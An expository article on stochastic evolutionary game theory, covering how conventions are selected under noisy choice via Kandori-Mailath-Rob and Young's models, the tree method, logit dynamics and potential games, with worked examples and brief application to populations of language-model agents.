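# Which conventions populations of AI agents settle into: stochastic stability, logit dynamics and potential games

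## Conventions, coordination games and noisy choice

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow because the others do, even though another pattern would also have worked. Driving on the right is a convention, and so are the meanings of words. Stochastic evolutionary game theory studies which conventions a population reaches, and how long it keeps them, when its members keep adjusting to one another and sometimes make mistakes. Economists developed it from 1990 onwards with people and firms in mind. Since 2024 researchers have also watched conventions form among AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (a system trained on text to produce text) to read what other such programs have done and then act. Researchers do not yet know how far the older theory applies to these agents.

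### What counts as a convention

The standard philosophical account of conventions comes from David Lewis's 1969 book, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this account as still arguably the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants and do not mind which.

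Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that all conform, given that at least all but one do. A convention is arbitrary because there must be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that people would feel the same way about if it prevailed. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

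Economists require less of a convention than Lewis did. In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1996) defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has more than one. He means a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which nobody gains by deviating alone. In the population models that grew out of this work, a convention is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone in the population plays the same action of a coordination game. This definition does not require expectations or common knowledge, which makes it convenient for software because we don't have to decide what one program knows about what another knows. Some philosophers had already loosened Lewis's conditions for other reasons. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that convention still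 governs their speech.

### A game with two conventions

One small game is enough to work out most of the theory. Two players each choose action 1 or action 2, and the table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is in the left-hand column.

| | The other plays 1 | The other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Play 2 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose two agents each choose one of two file formats. Format 1 does more than format 2, but it is useless unless both agents choose it. An agent that chooses format 2 can still get something done if its partner chooses format 1.

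Everyone playing 1 is a convention, because a player who switched alone would drop from 4 to 2. Everyone playing 2 is also a convention, because a player who switched alone would drop from 3 to 0. Both pass Lewis's test that each player should want the others to conform, since a player of 1 prefers a partner who plays 1 (4 against 0) and a player of 2 prefers one who plays 2 (3 against 2). The second comparison fails in the stag hunt, a closely related game, because hunting hare yields the same payoff whatever the partner does. Seumas Miller pointed out that hunting hare is therefore not a convention in Lewis's sense.

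Suppose the members of a population are matched at random to play the game, and let p be the share of the others who play 1. Action 1 has an average payoff of 4p, and action 2 has an average payoff of 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, so action 1 is better when p is greater than 3/5. At p = 3/5 the two actions have the same average payoff, which gives the game a third equilibrium. A population will not stay there for long, because a few more players of 1 make 1 the better choice for everyone, and a few fewer make 2 better.

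Convention 1 is payoff-dominant because it gives everyone the highest payoff. Convention 2 is risk-dominant because, against a player who is equally likely to choose either action, action 2 earns 2.5 on average while action 1 earns 2.

Rational players can settle on either convention. Each player should match what they expect the others to play, and either expectation comes true if everyone holds it. Knowing that the others are rational does not help, because their best choice also depends on what they expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both kinds of dominance, tried to settle such cases by reasoning alone, and in 1988 they gave priority to payoff dominance. By 1995 Harsanyi preferred risk dominance instead. The restaurant example is even harder for this approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because nothing logically distinguishes one restaurant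 from the other.

Lewis's own answer was that people choose the salient option, the one that stands out. He took the idea from Thomas Schelling, who had asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they could not talk beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Margaret Gilbert objected that an option's standing out gives nobody a reason to choose it unless the others will choose it too, which was the original problem. The population models take up another answer, that people learn from experience what the others do. According to Newton's *Building Stable Conventions* (2018), Lewis had already suggested that conventions might arise among people who follow simple adaptive rules. In 1993 Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, formalized this suggestion mathematically.

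### Three agents adjusting to one another

The mathematics is that of Markov chains, which an example with three agents can illustrate. Suppose they play the game above repeatedly. At each step, a randomly chosen agent looks at what the other two are doing and chooses the action with the highest payoff against them. The state of the population is the number of agents playing 1, so there are four states, from 0 to 3. A change from one state to another is a transition. The process is a Markov chain because the probability of each transition depends only on the present state, not on how the population reached it.

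An agent who sees one player of 1 and one player of 2 is facing a share of 50%. That is below the 60% threshold, so the agent chooses 2. Only an agent who sees two players of 1 will choose 1. The rest follows:

- In state 3 every agent sees two players of 1 and keeps playing 1. In state 0 every agent keeps playing 2. These states are absorbing, which means that the process never leaves them once it is there.
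- In state 1 the players of 2 have no reason to change. Sooner or later chance picks the lone player of 1, who switches, and the population is in state 0.
- In state 2 the outcome depends on the draw. With probability 1/3 chance picks the lone player of 2, who switches and completes convention 1. With probability 2/3 it picks a player of 1, who switches to 2, and from there the population can only go on to convention 2.

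The basin of attraction of a convention is the set of states from which this noiseless adjustment always leads to that convention. State 1 is in the basin of convention 2. State 2 is in neither basin, since adjustment from it can lead to either convention. In a large population, such in-between states are a tiny fraction of all states, and the basins meet at the 60% mark.

Without noise, the result depends on history. Two populations with the same game and the same rule can settle into different conventions because they started differently or because their early random draws differed, and neither will ever leave its convention. Such differences are common among people. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) lists local conformity combined with global diversity among the typical features of social norms, and gives the example of doctors in different American regions who treat the same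 condition in markedly different ways although the costs are the same. Similarly, the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria long had different railway gauges.

If the agent who is choosing takes the worse action one time in ten, no state is absorbing any more, because a mistake can always break up a convention. The population can then get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. Sandholm explains in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the share of time the process spends in each state over an unlimited run, wherever it started.

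With three agents, we can calculate the share of time in each state by comparing moves up and down. The state changes by at most one at a time, so over a long run the number of moves from 0 to 1 and the number from 1 to 0 differ by at most one. The population moves up from state 0 with probability 1/10, when the chosen agent errs. It moves down from state 1 with probability 1/3 × 9/10 = 3/10, when the chosen agent is the only one playing 1 and it chooses correctly. For these moves to balance, the population must spend three times as long in state 0 as in state 1. By the same reasoning, state 1 is nine times as common as state 2, and state 3 is three times as common as state 2.

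| Agents playing 1 | Where noiseless adjustment leads | Long-run share of time with one mistake in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays (convention 2) | 67.5% |
| 1 | to convention 2 | 22.5% |
| 2 | to either | 2.5% |
| 3 | stays (convention 1) | 7.5% |

The population spends nine times as long in convention 2 as in convention 1, although convention 1 pays everybody more. A single mistake can be enough to move the population out of convention 1, but leaving convention 2 takes at least two. If the agents err one time in a hundred, the ratio becomes 99 to 1. Theorists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer.

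Sandholm computed the long-run behavior of 100 agents playing a stag hunt. Hunting hare always yields a payoff of 2, while hunting stag yields 3 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. One choice in ten is random. Stag is the better choice only when more than two thirds of the population hunts it. In the long run, the population spends nearly all its time in states where at least 88 agents hunt hare.

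A little permanent noise thus removes the dependence on history in the long run, but this can take a very long time. If three agents start in convention 1 and err once in a million choices, they will make a million choices on average before anyone deviates. An observer of the first hundred thousand choices will most likely see only convention 1. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally likely. Under the logit rule, mistakes that lose an agent more payoff are rarer, which can change the long-run shares.

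### Populations of AI agents

In the experiments relevant to this theory, a population of AI agents consists of many copies of one language model, or of several models, and each agent chooses after seeing some information about the others' choices. That information differs between experiments. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a single model meet in random pairs and each pick a name from a list. Each agent saw only a record of its own last few meetings and scored points when the two names matched. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) showed each agent the current opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), the population combines twelve agents of a larger model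 with twelve of a smaller one from the same family.

Names are the simplest of these conventions, and it matters little which name a population settles on. The choice of format matters more in practice. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, noted that people writing a contract don't negotiate over every possible form, but take the standard one and fill in the blanks. Programs that exchange messages or hand work to one another similarly need standard forms. AI agents may already be developing shared conventions outside the laboratory. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and report that the agents converged on norms particular to each community and enforced them. This is weaker evidence about AI agents than a controlled experiment would provide, because there is still debate about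 how much of the platform's activity comes from humans (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026).

Shared positions on contested questions matter most for safety. De Marzo and colleagues argue that agents can keep one another in a position even when each would lean the opposite way in an evenly split group. But these agents receive no payoff for agreeing, so strictly speaking they are not playing a coordination game. The theory can apply to them only if the majority influences their choices as a payoff would.

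The long-run theory could predict which convention a population of AI agents settles on if the agents respond to one another roughly as players who choose well and occasionally err, and if they keep interacting long enough for their errors to move the group from one convention to another. Groups that started in different conventions would then come to spend most of their time in the same one, and a developer who had measured how single agents choose could predict which one. If either condition fails, the developer will also need to know where the group started, and perhaps what its first few members happened to do.

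## Rare mistakes select the risk-dominant convention, 1990 to 1993

With three agents, a single mistake could break up convention 1, while convention 2 withstood one mistake and gave way only to two. To find out whether something similar holds for larger populations and other games, theorists needed a definition of long-run stability under noise and a way to compute it. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, supplied both. (Sandholm's later survey has the same main title.)

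Foster and Young published in a biology journal, where the usual test was evolutionary stability. A strategy passes if, once everyone uses it, a small group of newcomers using another strategy earns less than the rest. Both actions pass in the file-format game. If a few agents play 2 while the rest play 1, those few earn about 2 each and the rest earn about 4. If a few play 1 while the rest play 2, those few earn about 0 and the rest earn about 3. But the test covers only one small disturbance, after which the population has unlimited time to recover. They studied disturbances that never stop, so a second and a third can arrive before the population has recovered from the first.

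They added a small random disturbance to the share of the population using each strategy, and studied where the population spends its time as the disturbance shrinks towards zero. Their stochastically stable set is the smallest set of states that the population is almost always in or very near once the disturbance is weak enough. For a finite population whose members occasionally err, this is in effect the definition used with the three agents.

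### The cost of moving against the drift

To compute the stable set, Foster and Young used a theory by the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell about systems that follow a steady drift and also receive small random pushes. In a population game, the drift is the average direction in which the agents' adjustments move the population. Sandholm explains that the probability that the population stays close to this average motion over any fixed period approaches 1 as the population grows. Over an unlimited period, the population does not stay close to it. Freidlin and Wentzell (2012) write in *Markov Perturbations on Large Time Intervals* that random perturbations "in a long enough time" carry the system from one basin of attraction to another.

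Freidlin and Wentzell assign a number, called the action, to every path the system could take. The action is half the squared difference between the path's velocity and the drift, integrated over the duration of the path, so a path that follows the drift has zero action. If the noise has strength ε, the probability that the system stays close to a path with action C is roughly exp(−C/ε).

Suppose a cork floats in a channel where the current runs at 1 metre per second, and random pushes have to carry it 1 metre upstream. If it travels upstream at speed u, the pushes must supply a velocity of u + 1 for 1/u seconds. The path's action, which is half the square of that velocity multiplied by the time, is therefore (u + 1)²/(2u). The action is 2.25 both at half a metre per second, where the pushes must last longer, and at 2 metres per second, where they must be stronger. It is lowest at 1 metre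 per second, where it equals 2. When ε is 0.01, the path with the lowest action is about 70 billion times as likely as either of the others. So if the cork does get upstream when the noise is weak, it almost certainly took a path close to that one.

The same reasoning applies to a system with two stable states. The pushes only have to carry it to the edge of its current basin, because the drift then takes it to the other state. The difficulty of moving from one stable state to the other is therefore the least pushing needed to climb out of the first basin. If there are more than two stable states, Freidlin and Wentzell reduce the system to a map with one point for each stable state and one difficulty for each ordered pair. They then compare trees of the easiest paths on this map to compute how much of its time the system spends near each state.

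Foster and Young had applied their noise to the population as a whole. In 1993 two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* put the noise into the decisions of individual agents, which made the difficulty of each change much easier to interpret. When each mistake has probability ε, a change that requires k separate mistakes has a probability of about a constant times εᵏ, and the exponent k is the resistance of the change. The path of least resistance between two conventions can then be found by counting mistakes.

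### A population that reacts to the present

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a single population in which everyone plays the same game in the same role. In each period, the action that currently has the higher payoff gains users and the other loses them. In the simplest version, everyone switches at once to the best reply to the population's play in the previous period, and nobody remembers anything earlier. Each player may also mutate, independently and with the same small probability, which means changing action for reasons unrelated to payoffs.

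*Population Games* (Blume, 1995) describes a version in which agents revise their choices one at a time, at random moments, and otherwise keep their last choice. The three agents also behaved this way. The count of mistakes is nearly the same in both versions, but it is easier to follow when agents revise one at a time.

In a population of 100 agents playing the file-format game, each agent responds to the other 99, and action 1 is the better choice when more than 60% of them play it. If everyone plays 1 and 40 agents switch to 2 by mistake, each remaining player of 1 sees only 59 others playing 1, just under 60% of 99. That agent will choose 2 when its turn comes, and the rest can follow without any further mistakes. If everyone plays 2, 60 agents must switch to 1 by mistake before a remaining player of 2 has reason to switch. The resistance is therefore 40 for leaving convention 1 and 60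 for leaving convention 2.

When there are two actions and agents revise one at a time, comparing moves up and down also gives the exact share of time the population spends in each convention, as it did with three agents. There are 100 steps between the state where everyone plays 2 and the state where everyone plays 1. On the first 60, the mistake is to move up, and on the last 40 it is to move down. Forty of the first 60 cancel against the last 40, leaving 20. The population therefore spends ((1 − ε)/ε)²⁰ times as long in convention 2 as in convention 1. With one mistake in ten, this is 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion. With three agents, the difference was one mistake and the ratio was 9.

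Kandori and colleagues proved that in any symmetric game with two actions and two conventions, the risk-dominant convention survives in a large population as mutations become rare. Risk dominance and survival both depend on the share of the population that must play action 1 before action 1 becomes the better choice. Action 2 is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against a partner who tosses a coin, exactly when this threshold is above one half. In that case, more than half the population must mutate to leave convention 2, and less than half to leave convention 1.

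The payoff for meeting a partner with the wrong format therefore matters as much as the payoff for success. Suppose that format 2, like format 1, earned nothing in a mismatch. The payoffs would then be 4p for action 1 and 3(1 − p) for action 2, so the threshold would fall from 3/5 to 3/7. About 57% of the population would have to make mistakes to leave convention 1, compared with about 43% to leave convention 2, so convention 1 would prevail. Kandori and colleagues state as a special case that the payoff-dominant convention is selected if the worst payoff an agent can get is the same for both actions.

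### Young's adaptive play

The other paper, *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), assumed much less about what people can observe. Young called its model adaptive play, and *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) describes how it works. In each period, one player is drawn for each role in the game from a separate class of people for that role, and everyone else does nothing. Each player drawn looks at k plays, sampled at random from the last m, and treats them as representative of what the other side will do. The player then chooses the best reply to that sample or, with a small probability, makes a mistake and chooses something else.

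The state is now the list of the last m plays rather than the number of people who currently favour each action. A convention is a list in which all m plays are the same strict equilibrium (one where anyone who deviates alone is worse off). Every sample from such a list contains only that equilibrium, so without mistakes the players repeat it and the list stays the same.

If each player saw the whole list instead of part of it, pairs could fail to coordinate forever. Bokrantz shows this with a game in which two players approach each other and each can yield or not. If exactly one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets √2. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose that in each of the last m plays the two players made the same choice as each other, and that both new players read the whole list. They see the same evidence, so they make the same choice and get nothing, and so will every pair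 after them. (The payoff of √2 rules out ties that could break the pattern.) If each player sees only a sample, the two samples will sometimes differ, and then one player may yield while the other does not.

If agents make no mistakes, partial samples are enough to bring the population to a convention, provided that the game is weakly acyclic. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any combination of actions, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time ends in a strict equilibrium. Young shows that there is a number of periods M and a probability p above zero such that, wherever the process starts, it reaches a convention within M periods with probability at least p. The chance that it has not reached one after rM periods is therefore at most (1 − p)ʳ, which goes to zero as r grows.

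Mistakes then move the population between conventions. Suppose that senders and receivers of files each look at 7 plays out of the last 30, and a player chooses format 1 if the other side used it in at least 5 of the 7. Three mistakes by senders are enough to move the population from convention 1 to convention 2. A receiver who happens to draw all three will choose format 2. Several receivers in a row may do so before the mistakes drop out of the last 30 plays, and senders then begin to draw plays in which receivers used format 2. These draws take some luck, but their probability does not shrink as mistakes become rarer, so they add nothing to the resistance. Moving from convention 2 to convention 1 takes five mistakes, so convention 2 is again the harder one to leave. Young proved that in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, only a risk-dominant one can be stochastically stable.

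The resistances 3 and 5 depend on the sample size and would be the same for ten thousand agents as for ten. The agents in Ashery and colleagues' naming experiments also base their choices on a few past plays, though each uses only its own.

The result no longer holds if the sampling changes slightly. Bokrantz describes a model by Sjaak Hurkens in which players draw past plays with replacement, so the same play can appear several times in one sample. A single mistaken play of format 2 can then fill all seven places. One mistake is enough to move the population out of either convention, so both remain stochastically stable and risk dominance no longer determines which is selected. Whether rare mistakes select a convention therefore depends on whether agents can count one event as several, as people do when they hear the same story from different friends.

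### The tree method

When there are only two conventions, one comparison of resistances settles the matter. For any larger number, Young proved a general theorem that turns the trees of Freidlin and Wentzell into a procedure:

1. Set the probability of mistakes to zero and find the recurrent classes. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves, and within which it can get from any state to any other.
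2. For every ordered pair of recurrent classes, find the smallest number of mistakes that can take the process from the first to the second. This number is the resistance between them.
3. Choose one class as the root. Draw one arrow out of every other class so that following the arrows always leads to the root. Such a drawing is a tree. Add up the resistances of its arrows, and find the tree with the lowest total. Young calls this total the stochastic potential of the root.
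4. Repeat step 3 with every class as the root. The stochastically stable states are those in the class with the lowest stochastic potential, or in several classes if there is a tie.

In coordination games, the recurrent classes are usually the conventions. Blume proves that a single state forms a recurrent class exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. He also gives a game with two recurrent classes, one of which contains several states that play keeps moving among without ever settling.

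The trees come from an exact formula for Markov chains. The long-run share of time spent in a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it. Each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. When mistakes are rare, this product is about a constant times ε to the power of the tree's total resistance. As ε shrinks, the tree with the lowest total resistance outweighs all the others.

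With two conventions, each root has only one tree, which is a single arrow. The tree into convention 2 takes 40 mistakes and the tree into convention 1 takes 60, as before. With three conventions there are nine trees in total, and with ten there are a billion. Standard algorithms can find the tree that takes the fewest mistakes without listing them all.

### A third format changes the winner

Now add a third format to the game. The payoffs between formats 1 and 2 stay as they were.

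| | The other plays 1 | The other plays 2 | The other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Play 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Play 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each format is the best reply to itself, so there are three conventions. Moving from convention 1 to convention 2 still takes mistakes by 40% of the population. If a share q of a population in convention 2 plays 3 by mistake, action 3 pays 2 + q and action 2 pays 3 − 3q, so 3 is better once q exceeds 25%. If a share q of a population in convention 3 plays 1 by mistake, action 1 pays 2 + 2q and action 3 pays 3 − 2q, so 1 is better once q exceeds 25%.

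The changes in the opposite directions require more mistakes, and the route that requires the fewest is indirect. Going straight from convention 2 to convention 1 requires mistakes by 60% of the population, but going through convention 3 requires 25% for each of the two steps, or 50% in total. The table gives the lowest total for each pair, as a share of the population.

| | To convention 1 | To convention 2 | To convention 3 |
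|---|---|---|---|
| From convention 1 | | 40% | 65% (through 2) |
| From convention 2 | 50% (through 3) | | 25% |
| From convention 3 | 25% | 65% (through 1) | |

Comparing the conventions in pairs gives no answer here. Convention 2 risk-dominates convention 1, convention 3 risk-dominates convention 2, and convention 1 risk-dominates convention 3. The trees do give an answer. For each root the cheapest tree is a chain:

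| Root | Cheapest tree | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 1 | 2 → 3 → 1 | 25% + 25% = 50% |
| Convention 2 | 3 → 1 → 2 | 25% + 40% = 65% |
| Convention 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 40% + 25% = 65% |

Convention 1 has the lowest total, so rare mistakes select it. It lost to convention 2 when there were only two formats, and its payoffs against format 2 have not changed. With format 3 available, mistakes can easily move the population from convention 2 to format 3, and from there to convention 1. Adding format 3 therefore changes the outcome, even though the population almost never uses it in the long run. A developer who compared only the two formats in common use would wrongly predict convention 2.

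The example also shows that the tree method works for processes that are not reversible. The moves that need the fewest mistakes run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, so in the long run the population cycles in that direction far more often than in the other. This cannot happen with two actions and agents who revise one at a time, because the population then moves along a line and must return the way it came. Blume notes that the stationary distribution is easy to solve for when each move balances its own reverse, but hard to solve for by hand when only the total flow into and out of each state balances. The tree method avoids this difficulty because it requires finding only the trees with the fewest mistakes, not the full distribution.

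Young used trees in 1996 to study norms about property in marriage. A couple can agree that the woman owns everything, that the man does, or that they own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and the other partner 1, joint owners get 3 each, and a couple who cannot agree get nothing. Where women own everything, men do better to propose male ownership once more than one woman in six proposes it by mistake, and joint ownership once more than one in four proposes that. Where couples own jointly, three in eight members of one sex must err before the other sex has reason to change. The tree into joint ownership that needs the fewest mistakes runs from one unequal norm to the other and then to joint ownership, for a total of 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. The smallest total for a tree into either unequal norm is 13/24, so rare mistakes favour joint ownership.

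Joint ownership would still win if it paid each partner more than √5, or about 2.24, even if the couple earned less in total than under sole ownership. Young's explanation is that norms with lopsided payoffs are easy to dislodge, because a few mistakes are enough to tempt the group that does badly to switch. He warned against taking the example too literally.

The trees give a simple rule for games in which both players always receive the same payoff and every mismatch gives them zero. Young shows that the convention with the highest payoff is then stochastically stable, however many others there are. Moving from a worse convention to the best one takes mistakes by less than half the population, while leaving the best one takes mistakes by more than half. If all the conventions have the same payoff, every move takes mistakes by half the population, so every convention is stochastically stable.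 A population choosing among equally good names is in this position, so the theory with equally likely mistakes does not predict which name will win.

### What the proofs take for granted

The 1993 results are theorems, but how well their assumptions fit a given population remains open. One assumption is that all mistakes are about equally likely. Young's theorem allows the rates to differ by a constant factor, for example if some agents err twice as often as others, because only the number of mistakes matters in the limit as mistakes become rare. If some mistakes become rare much faster than others, a different convention may win.

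The proofs also assume that agents err independently. Young considered the case where a new idea occurs to a group of people at once, and all of them act on it in the next period. If each idea occurs to 20 people in a population of 100, leaving convention 1 takes two ideas and leaving convention 2 takes three, so rare mistakes still select convention 2. Young concluded that shared mistakes make no difference as long as each affects a small enough part of the population. But if each idea occurs to 60 people, one idea is enough to leave either convention, and rare mistakes no longer select between them. Copies of one language model that misread the same message in the same way could produce shared mistakes on this scale.

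Finally, the theorems assume the population has unlimited time. Three agents had to wait for only one mistake, but forty mistakes in close succession among 100 agents may take far longer to occur than any population of agents will exist.

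## Logit choice and potential games, 1993 to 1996

Counting mistakes treats them all alike, even though some lose an agent more payoff than others. In the file-format game, an agent that plays action 2 against a partner who plays action 1 loses 2, and an agent that plays action 1 against a partner who plays action 2 loses 3. When the population is close to the 60% threshold, an agent loses almost nothing by choosing the worse action. In *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), Lawrence Blume instead assumed that agents make a mistake less often the more payoff they lose by it. For a class of games that includes the file-format game, this assumption gives an exact formula for the share of time the population spends in each state, at any level of noise.

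### Costly mistakes are rarer

Blume's agents follow the logit rule, under which an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its payoff). Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, write it as

probability that agent i chooses a = exp(β uᵢ(a)) / Σ_b exp(β uᵢ(b)),

where uᵢ(a) is the payoff agent i would get from action a given what the others are doing now, and the sum runs over all of i's actions. The number β is the inverse noise. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choice approaches the exact best reply.

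With two actions, the logarithm of the odds between them is β times the difference in their payoffs. Against a partner who plays 1, the payoff from action 1 is 2 higher than the payoff from action 2. At β = 1 the odds of choosing action 1 are therefore e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the agent mistakenly chooses action 2 12% of the time. Against a partner who plays 2, action 2 has the higher payoff by 3, and the agent mistakenly chooses action 1 5% of the time. At β = 2 the two error rates fall to 1.8% and 0.25%. The error that loses less payoff is thus 2.5 times as common as the other at β = 1 and 7 times as common at β = 2. Young allows error rates to differ by a constant factor, but this does not cover the logit rule, because the ratio grows without limit as β increases.

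Blume traces this kind of random choice to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, and gives three reasons to assume it: people experiment, their preferences vary, and their reasoning has limits that the model leaves out. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, derive the logit rule from agents who always take the action they like best. An agent's preference for an action equals the action's payoff in the table plus a random term that the modeller cannot see. If the random terms follow a bell-shaped curve called the extreme value distribution, the agents' choices follow the logit rule exactly.

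As in the earlier examples, agents revise one at a time, at random moments. This gives the same long-run shares as picking one agent at random at every step. The agents respond only to what the others are doing at that moment and do not plan ahead.

### One function for every player's gain

The formula applies to potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley analysed in a 1996 paper. An exact potential is a single function Φ of all players' actions. Whenever any player alone changes action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

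The file-format game has a potential function Φ, which we can set to 0 when the two players mismatch. If the player choosing 2 then switches to 1, their payoff rises from 2 to 4, so Φ must be 2 when both play 1. If the player choosing 1 switches to 2 instead, their payoff rises from 0 to 3, so Φ must be 3 when both play 2.

| | The other plays 1 | The other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 2 | 0 |
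| Play 2 | 0 | 3 |

Monderer and Shapley gave a test for whether a game has an exact potential. Two players take turns to change action and then take turns to change back, which makes a cycle of four steps. The game has an exact potential if and only if the payoff changes of the players who move add up to zero around every such cycle. In the file-format game, call the players A and B and start with both playing 1:

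1. A switches to 2 while B plays 1, and A's payoff changes by −2.
2. B switches to 2 while A plays 2, and B's payoff changes by +3.
3. A switches back to 1 while B plays 2, and A's payoff changes by −3.
4. B switches back to 1 while A plays 1, and B's payoff changes by +2.

The sum is zero. Blume notes that every symmetric game with two actions has a potential. In such a game, the changes from the two switches against a player of 1 always cancel, and so do those from the two switches against a player of 2. With three actions, the changes may not cancel. In the game with a third format, if A alternates between 1 and 2 while B alternates between 1 and 3, the changes are −2, +2, +2 and +3. These add up to 5, so that game has no exact potential.

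The potential reflects only what a player would lose by deviating alone, which is 2 from convention 1 and 3 from convention 2. It does not measure how well the players do. Convention 2 has the higher potential, 3 compared with 2, although the two players receive 6 in total under it and 8 under convention 1. If every agent received 10 extra whenever its partner used format 1, each would receive 14 under convention 1 and still 3 under convention 2, but the potential would stay the same because nobody's loss from deviating would change.

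When each agent plays the game with several partners and adds up the payoffs, the population's potential is the sum of the potentials of all the pairs who play. Auletta and colleagues give this result for any network whose links are two-player potential games, even if the games differ from link to link. Ortiz (2015), in *Graphical Potential Games*, proved a converse. If agents on a network respond only to their partners and the game has a potential, that potential must be a sum of terms that each involve only agents who are all partners of one another.

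Whether the game has a potential can depend on whether agents add up their payoffs or average them. Blume and Durlauf consider three agents in a line, where the middle one has two partners and the others have one. If each agent responds to its average payoff per partner, the game has no potential, because the middle agent gives each neighbour half the weight that the neighbour gives it. If each agent responds to its total payoff, the weights are equal and a potential exists. When everyone has the same number of partners, averaging only rescales β, so it doesn't affect whether a potential exists. Differences between agents can also prevent the game from having a potential. Blume and Durlauf find that in a population where everyone meets everyone, the closed formula holds only if all agents put the same weight on conforming. A population that combines two language models would fail this condition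 if one followed the majority more closely than the other.

### From one revision to the long run

In a potential game under the logit rule, the population's share of time in a state x is

π(x) = exp(β Φ(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(β Φ) over all states and makes the shares add up to one. Physicists call this a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. To derive it, it is enough to look at a single revision.

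Take two states x and y that differ only in the action of agent i. To go from x to y, chance must pick agent i, with probability 1/N in a population of N agents, and i must choose its action in y. To go back, chance must pick i again and i must choose its action in x. The other agents do the same thing in both states, so the sum in the denominator of the logit rule is the same for both moves. It cancels, and so does 1/N:

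P(x→y) / P(y→x) = exp(β uᵢ(y)) / exp(β uᵢ(x)) = exp(β [uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)]).

Because the game has a potential, the payoff difference equals Φ(y) − Φ(x). Multiplying out gives

exp(β Φ(x)) × P(x→y) = exp(β Φ(y)) × P(y→x).

If the share of time the population spends in each state is proportional to exp(β Φ), the move from x to y happens as often as the move back, a condition called detailed balance. The condition holds for every possible move because each move changes only one agent's action. The flow into each state therefore equals the flow out, so these shares are the stationary distribution.

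If one state has a lower potential than another by an amount d, the population spends exp(−βd) times as long in it as in the other. As β grows, this ratio goes to zero when a state below the maximum potential is compared with one at the maximum. The stochastically stable states are therefore those with the highest potential, and a convention with a lower potential is only a local maximum.

The derivation requires that all agents share a potential and revise their choices one at a time. In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) show that the logit rule may not select the state with the highest potential in games that are not exact potential games. Auletta and colleagues proved that if all agents revise at once, detailed balance holds only in some potential games. The long-run shares can also be quite different from those under one-at-a-time revision.

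Kolmogorov's test shows whether a process is reversible, meaning that it satisfies detailed balance, without requiring its stationary distribution. A process is reversible if and only if, for every closed loop of states, the product of the transition probabilities around the loop is the same in both directions. Blume explains that for these models checking four-step loops is enough, because larger loops can be built from them.

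Under the logit rule, the product in one direction divided by the product in the other is exp(β × the sum of the payoff changes around the loop). Kolmogorov's test for the process and Monderer and Shapley's test for the game are therefore the same test. In the cycle with the third format, the payoff changes add up to 5. At β = 1, the product in one direction is e⁵, or about 148, times the product in the other, so the process is not reversible. Reversibility can also be observed because, as Blume and Durlauf put it, a reversible process that has reached its long-run distribution has the same statistics when its record runs backwards.

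### Three agents on a triangle

Suppose three agents are linked in a triangle, and each plays the file-format game with both of the others and adds up its two payoffs. If all three play 1, each of the three pairs has potential 2, so the total potential Φ is 6. If all three play 2, Φ is 9. If two play 1 and one plays 2, only one pair matches and Φ is 2. If one plays 1 and two play 2, Φ is 3. Each mixed split can occur in three ways, depending on which agent differs from the other two, so its share of the time is three times exp(β Φ) divided by Z.

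| | Potential | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All play 2 | 9 | 12.5% | 68.3% | 94.3% | 99.75% |
| One plays 1 | 3 | 37.5% | 10.2% | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| Two play 1 | 2 | 37.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 0.0002% |
| All play 1 | 6 | 12.5% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 0.25% |

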